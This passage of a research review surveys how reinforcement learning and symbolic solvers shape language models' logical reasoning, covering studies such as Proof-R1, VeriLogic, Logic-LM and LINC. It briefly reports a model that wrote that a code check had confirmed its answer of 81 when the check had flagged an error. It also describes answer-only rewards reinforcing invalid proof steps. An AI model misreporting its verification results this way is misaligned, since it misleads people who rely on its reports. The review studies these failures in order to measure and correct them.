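Experiments with invented tasks can show more precisely what reinforcement learning contributes, because researchers control what the model has seen. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model a kind of arithmetic with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to apply. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

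The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model to work forwards through the operations, a second to work backwards from the result, and a third to use either method at random. All three got about 80% of short problems right. They then trained each version with rewards on longer problems. The forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, but the version trained on both methods reached at least 95%. It had learned to work forwards when the problem gave the start and backwards when it gave the result.

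Neither of the other two versions discovered the missing method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1 may have a similar origin, and that training made a useful habit more common instead of creating it. In this experiment, the earlier examples determined how much the rewards could improve the model. The result does not rule out that a larger model, trained for longer, could find a new method.

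### Combining known steps

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. They first taught a model what various functions do to a string of letters, then rewarded it for working out the result of applying two functions in a row. The model learned to handle pairs it had not trained on, as well as longer sequences of functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

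In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues say other studies may have missed this kind of learning because pass@k has little room to improve when a base model can already solve most of a test's problems within many attempts. They also report that rewarding the model for the separate functions was not enough to teach it to combine them.

This last point helps reconcile several results that seem to conflict. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with rewards on two separate mathematical skills became good at each but nearly always failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks worked better than training on their parts. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of joined mathematics problems, then tested them on problems joined in threes. A 4-billion-parameter model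 reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 80.4%, compared with 70.1%. Models apparently need practice at combining skills, but can then handle longer combinations than they practiced.

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence because they could check every step. They trained a small transformer from scratch on strings of letters and rules for shortening them. For instance, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution was longer than that.

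The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that never appeared as single steps in the pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, yet most of the new shortcuts were valid, and the model reused them on other problems.

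The researchers then repeated the main experiment on Qwen3-4B, this time with the task of simplifying Boolean circuits, which consist of operations such as "and", "or" and "not". Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to logic. The results were similar, and some shortcuts worked on kinds of problem that had not required them in training. But the shortcuts also depended on pretraining, since they emerged only if the original text had taught the model to link simplifying steps together. Abdulsalam and colleagues describe RL as building on "weak procedural ingredients" from the base model.

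More reliable steps can also let a model solve new problems. If a proof needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes many apparently new abilities to this effect. Practice on short problems makes each step more reliable, so the model often completes long solutions that it practically never completed before. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

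### What this says about learning logic from text

If RLVR only brings out existing abilities, then text-only training teaches more reasoning than a base model's scores suggest, but the model uses it unreliably. If RLVR adds abilities that the base model lacked, then text-only training failed to teach them, and checked rewards make up for that failure.

The experiments support both answers. Text can teach a model individual steps and some methods, and reinforcement learning can teach it to choose among them, carry them out reliably and join them in new ways. For logic, joining steps matters most, because even a complete set of basic rules, like the one behind Morishita and colleagues' proofs, is of little use to a model that can't chain them.

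A high pass@k can also overstate what a base model knows. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts may be unable to tell which solution is right. On ZebraLogic's puzzles, for example, GPT-4o's most common answer was often wrong even when one of its attempts was right. A checker can pick out the rare correct solution, but the definition of text-only training excludes training with a checker.

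A hidden ability in a modern base model does not necessarily come from text that people wrote, since the corpus may include solutions written by models trained with reinforcement learning. To find out what models learn from human text, researchers would have to repeat these comparisons on a model whose corpus contained no such solutions.

### Right answers from wrong proofs

Rewarding only the final answer has a particular weakness in logic, where the answer is often one of two or three words. Suppose a model is given three premises: if the alarm rings, the dog barks; if the dog barks, the baby wakes; and the alarm rings. The model correctly infers that the dog barks, then writes, "The dog barks, and if the alarm rings, the dog barks, so the baby wakes." The conclusion follows from the three premises, but not from the two that the model cites. A reward for the answer makes this faulty step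 more likely, along with the rest of the solution.

A solver can catch the mistake. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain the method with a similar example, written in symbols, in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. For each step, the solver tests whether the cited premises and the denial of the conclusion could all be true together. For the first step they can't, so the step is valid. The second step is invalid because nothing in its cited premises connects the dog to the baby, so they could all be true even if its conclusion were false.

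The researchers used two formal checkers, Z3 and Isabelle, to label 40,000 steps written by language models. Half of the steps came from Morishita and colleagues' logic problems and the rest from formal proofs about school mathematics. Overall, half of the steps were wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to predict whether a step is right. Unlike Z3 and Isabelle, the resulting step checkers can read ordinary English.

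The training transferred well to finding errors in written mathematics. The chance that the Llama checker would score a correct step above an incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3%. The gains were smaller when Kamoi and colleagues used the checkers to pick the best of seven solutions. Compared with the same models without the extra training, average accuracy on two logic tests rose from 48.9% to 50.6% with the Llama checker and from 54.2% to 56.6% with the Qwen one. The study did not use the checkers as rewards, so it can't show that they are better than rewards for answers. The trained checker could also be too strict. For example, it marked down a solution for rounding 5.444… to 5.44.

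### Rewards for checked proofs

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, include a solver's checks in the reward. Their method, Proof-R1, requires each step to state its premises, conclusion and the rule it applies. A step scores 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if its conclusion doesn't follow, 0.3 if its conclusion follows but it misapplies the rule or makes no progress, and 1 if it passes every check. Later steps can rely only on conclusions the solver has accepted.

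Proof-R1 also rewards right answers, but it credits only the steps that the answer depends on. It finds them by tracing back from the final conclusion through the premises that each step cites. A valid but unhelpful step therefore gets no credit for a right answer. This addresses the problem Saparov and He found in 2022, that models often took such steps.

On the ProverQA test, Proof-R1 made an older Qwen model 3.2 points more accurate than the best of six alternatives did. The alternatives included GRPO with rewards for answers. The newer Qwen3-8B already answered nearly everything correctly, so its accuracy could hardly improve, but the quality of its proofs did improve, as the results on the hard problems show. The table compares the full method with a version without the solver's verdicts on individual steps.

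| Model | Training | Right answers | Steps passing the strictest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without verdicts | 37.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full method | 44.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without verdicts | 90.3% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Full method | 92.6% | 90.2% |

Without the verdicts, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer 90% of the time, even though over 40% of its steps failed the check. Some of those steps may have been valid inferences labeled with the wrong rule, since the strictest check covers the rule as well as the conclusion. Still, testing only the answers would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

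After training on ProverQA, Qwen3-8B also did better on two other tests. Its accuracy rose from 80.9% to 94.9% on ProofWriter, which uses generated rules like RuleTaker's, and from 88.9% to 90.8% on FOLIO's human-written problems. The FOLIO scores are consistent with 51 problems attempted three times each, which would make the gain three more right answers out of 153. In all these tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the premises in logical notation as well as English, so the models didn't have to translate the premises into logic.

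*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The model evaluates separately whether a statement is true, false or impossible to determine. It writes a proof for each of the first two possibilities, and the result of Lean's check on each proof affects only the part of the solution that contains it. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on 1,700 problems from six tests.

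| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No formal version of the problem | 80.7% |
| Formal version in Lean added | 90.0% |
| Then GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Then GRPO with rewards for answers | 92.7% |
| Then rewards for proofs as well | 93.7% |
| Then repair of failed proofs while answering | 96.5% |

The third, fourth and fifth rows describe separate training runs that started from the same model. Rewarding proofs as well as answers raised the score by about one point over rewarding answers alone. That is about 16 problems and could be chance. Repairing proofs while answering helped more, but that gain came from using a checker, not from what the model learned from its rewards.

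Most surprisingly, random rewards produced over two-thirds of the gain from rewards for answers, though they can't have taught the model any logic. Practice with the format may explain this, or the training may have strengthened habits the model already had. Either way, comparing the answer-trained model only with the original would have overstated the effect of rewarding answers. The rewards for proofs did affect what the model learned, though. When the researchers swapped the feedback for "true" and "false", accuracy fell to 72.8%.

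Like Zhang and colleagues, VeriLogic's developers tested the model on problems with formal versions. They also discarded any problem that failed their checks in Lean, so we can infer little from the scores about arguments that are hard to formalise. Together, the two studies give good evidence that solver rewards make written proofs more valid, and weaker evidence that the rewards produce more right answers. The improvement in proofs may matter more in logic, because a proof is supposed to show why the answer is right.

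### From puzzles to mathematics

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Hubert and colleagues described a system that used reinforcement learning to reach olympiad level in formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. Leading systems have also proved theorems that were previously open. These results show that systems built on language models can do difficult deductive work, but not how they learned to do it. The leading systems were trained on more than text prediction, and outsiders can't tell how much of their success came from text, from rewards for answers or proofs, or from long searches while attempting a problem.

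## Is it better to call a solver when answering?

A language model can translate a problem into logic and leave the deduction to a solver. This is a form of the architectural modularity that Mahowald and colleagues proposed. With models such as GPT-4, this approach helped most on long deductions and large puzzles with explicit rules. It often failed when a problem depended on information not stated in the text. Reasoning models now do many of these deductions without a solver, and there is little direct evidence on how much one would help them.

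### From English to a proof

Suppose a bridge is closed exactly when any of its warning lights is on. The north light is on and the south light is off. Is the bridge closed?

The model first writes each sentence as a formula. In the table, x stands for any one of the bridge's warning lights, ∃x means "for at least one x", ¬ means "not" and ↔ means "exactly when".

| English | Translation |
|---|---|
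| The bridge is closed exactly when any of its warning lights is on. | Closed ↔ ∃x On(x) |
| The north light is on. | On(north) |
| The south light is off. | ¬On(south) |
| Conclusion: the bridge is closed. | Closed |

A theorem prover then assumes the opposite of the conclusion, ¬Closed, and looks for a contradiction. If the bridge is not closed, the first premise implies that no warning light is on. But the north light is on, so the assumption is wrong and the conclusion is true. If the prover had found no contradiction, it would have assumed Closed instead, to check whether the conclusion was false. If it had found no contradiction there either, the answer would have been "uncertain".

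If the model misreads "any" as "every", it writes ∀ ("for all") in place of ∃, and the first premise becomes Closed ↔ ∀x On(x). Since the south light is off, the prover concludes that the bridge is open. A solver guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas it receives, so the proof is valid even though the answer is wrong, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

### Logic-LM and LINC

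Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, gave models a description of a formal notation and a few translated examples. The model translated each new problem, and one of four solvers, chosen to suit the test, worked out the answer. If the solver could not run the translation, the system used a chain of thought instead. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Solver |
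|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.4% | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| FOLIO | 69.1% | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 71.3% | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 33.3% | 35.1% | 43.0% |

Across these tests and three models, using the solver scored on average about 17 points higher than answering directly and 7 points higher than using a chain of thought. The paper reports these gains in relative terms, as 39.2% and 18.4%.

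On PrOntoQA, the solver could run all of GPT-4's translations, yet about a sixth of the answers were wrong, probably because GPT-4 mistranslated problems it could nearly always solve in English. On AR-LSAT, only 32.6% of the translations ran. When Pan and colleagues sent the solver's error messages back to the model, the share of FOLIO translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran did not improve. An error message can help a model find a missing bracket, but a wrong quantifier doesn't produce an error message.

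In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had the model translate each problem ten times, ran a prover on every version and took the most common answer. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 reached 98.3% this way, 26 points more than with a chain of thought. GPT-3.5 reached 96.4% and was nearly perfect even on five-step proofs. With a chain of thought, it did no better than guessing on proofs of two or more steps.

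The results on FOLIO's human-written problems were mixed. The prover raised the score of StarCoder+, a small open model, from 41.8% to 56.0%. GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% without it, which was not a significant difference. The Logic-LM experiments had found an eight-point gain for GPT-4 on the same test. Each study used only about 200 problems, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

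Olausson and colleagues found three kinds of translation error:

- Some translations left out facts too obvious to state. One problem said that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The formulas never said that Harry was a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge.
- Others hid information that the text did state. GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single property, which left the prover unable to infer that the man was German.
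- Some were not well-formed logic. This affected 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of StarCoder+'s.

When information is missing, the system usually answers "uncertain". It gave this answer for 57% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 41% for GPT-4's chain of thought, and therefore missed more of the conclusions that could be proved or disproved. But when it answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, versus 81% for the chain of thought. Confident errors like the one about the bridge were less common than missed conclusions.

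The two methods also failed on different problems. Both were wrong on only 21 of the 182 FOLIO problems, and 16 of those were ambiguous or faulty. Someone who always knew which method to trust would have been right about 88% of the time.

### Planning and execution

Sprague, Yin, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, compared chain of thought with direct answering across 110 papers. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, it raised the average only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Their own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

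To find out why, they separated planning from execution. In planning, the model writes the problem as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. For execution, they compared three ways of getting the answer from that plan on the same problems: the model answered immediately, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a solver ran it.

Making a plan accounted for little of the improvement. Working through the plan step by step helped much more, and using the solver worked best in most cases. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. It is universal because a model can also use it for questions about common sense, which a solver can't run.

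When a translation failed to run, Logic-LM fell back to a chain of thought. Here, the researchers instead substituted a random guess on multiple-choice questions and otherwise marked the answer wrong, so the solver's advantage did not depend on that fallback. But they tested only models prompted to write a chain of thought, not reasoning models.

### Checks between the steps

A model can also use a solver to check its work as it goes. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to do this. The model writes a step in English, then code that expresses the step formally. A program runs the code and returns the result, which the model reads before continuing.

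DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions for the training examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the formal steps. The researchers ran the code and discarded examples whose results did not fit the reasoning. They used supervised fine-tuning on about 14,000 examples, then reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on six tests of logic, mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | English only | With formal checks |
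|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.0% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.3% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.9% |

(The paper's text gives 36.5% for English-only fine-tuning, but the six scores average 36.3%.)

The 13.5-point gap after fine-tuning probably overstates the benefit of checking. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model averaged 43.7%, so the English-only model was a weak baseline. The model with checks was also trained on code written by Claude, and it could use code to calculate as well as to verify. When Cao and colleagues stopped requiring a formal verdict after every step and let the model calculate instead, its mathematics scores rose substantially.

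One error under the stricter rule shows that a correct verdict from the code does not guarantee a correct answer. The model was asked for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). It proposed 81, which is not a cube. Its code tested a muddled version of the claim and reported that the reasoning contained an error, but the model then wrote that the check had confirmed 81.

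### Training and answer time

The formal checks may have improved the model's scores because training on checked steps taught it to reason better, or because the results it received while answering let it correct its mistakes. Cao and colleagues never switched off the checker at answer time, so their experiment cannot separate these two effects. Running the fully trained model without the checker would show how much it had learned to do alone.

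The reward in their reinforcement learning depended on the final answer, the format and the number of calls to the checker, so valid steps were not rewarded directly either. The checker's verdicts affected the reward only if they changed what the model wrote next.

Olausson and colleagues did no training, so their gains came entirely from how the models answered. As a control, they asked models to write the formulas and then give the answer without a prover. This was generally no better than answering directly, which suggests that the prover was responsible for the improvement.

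*Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) introduced LoGiPT, a model trained to imitate a solver's reasoning steps instead of calling a solver when answering. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) prompts a model to reason in symbolic notation, without a solver or extra training, and reports results competitive with LoGiPT's. This does not necessarily conflict with the control experiment, in which models wrote the premises in symbols but not the deduction steps.

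The VeriLogic results described earlier allow a rough comparison, within one study, between checking proofs at answer time and checking them during training. Most of the benefit came from repairing proofs at answer time rather than rewarding them during training, but the model's high accuracy left little room for either to help.

Models can also be trained to translate problems for a solver. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) had a model choose a solver for each problem. With this system, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.0% on a mixture of five tests, compared with 48.7% when it answered directly. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations raised the 8.0% to 41.0%. A small coding model improved from 26.2% to 59.6%, slightly above its best score without a solver.

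### Large searches

Xu and colleagues' system, with GPT-4o as the translator, scored 92.1% on the same mixture, compared with 75.1% for the best method without a solver. The largest gains were on generated deduction problems and ordering puzzles, where the text states every rule.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) found an even larger effect on ZebraLogic's grid puzzles. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of them with a chain of thought and 71.7% when it wrote the clues as Python constraints for a solver. The higher score required a prompt with an example that translated a puzzle sentence by sentence. Without one, GPT-4o tended to write its own procedure for finding the answer and solved 38.1%.

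Even with the solver, accuracy fell to 12.5% on puzzles with six houses and six attributes. Translation errors accumulate as the number of clues grows, much as errors do in long proofs. The search can also take too long. When GPT-4o wrote Prolog, a logic programming language, it solved at least 65% of the puzzles at every size with up to 8 million possible arrangements, but none at any size with over 190 million. The sudden drop suggests that the programs searched inefficiently and ran out of time.

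GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. In the earlier ZebraLogic results, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did better without a solver than GPT-4o did here with one. A reasoning model with a solver might do better still, particularly on the largest puzzles. Testing the same recent model with and without a solver would show how much a solver still helps.

### Vague and unstated premises

A solver helps much less when the difficulty lies in the English. On EntailmentBank, a set of science explanations, He and Wang found that GPT-4o scored 81.8% with a chain of thought and 27.4% with Prolog. They gave it no example translation for this test, which may have widened the gap, but the explanations also relied on rules missing from the text. On FOLIO, the system that Xu and colleagues tested scored 69.1%, while GPT-4o scored 76.0% without a solver.

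Vague wording causes a different problem. "Tall players usually win" does not specify how tall a player must be or how often "usually" is. Someone has to settle both before a solver can use the sentence, and different choices may lead to different conclusions.

Missing premises are easier to supply, but adding them can change the argument. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) tested whether short explanations proved their conclusions. In one example, a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The prover could not reach that conclusion from the explanation, which said only that a man and a woman were at the park.

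With DeepSeek-V3 as the translator, the prover initially accepted 41%, 17% and 7% of the explanations in three sets of 100. After the model revised the rejected ones for up to ten rounds, the prover accepted 95%, 90% and 73%. The model could therefore usually find premises that made the argument valid, but those premises were not necessarily true, because a false rule such as "all animals are mammals" can also complete a proof.

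Contradictory premises are worse, because every conclusion follows from them. Quan and colleagues looked for contradictions by having the prover try to derive a statement that is always false. They had no equivalent formal test for a false premise, so they prompted the language model to compare the quantifiers in its formulas with its world knowledge.
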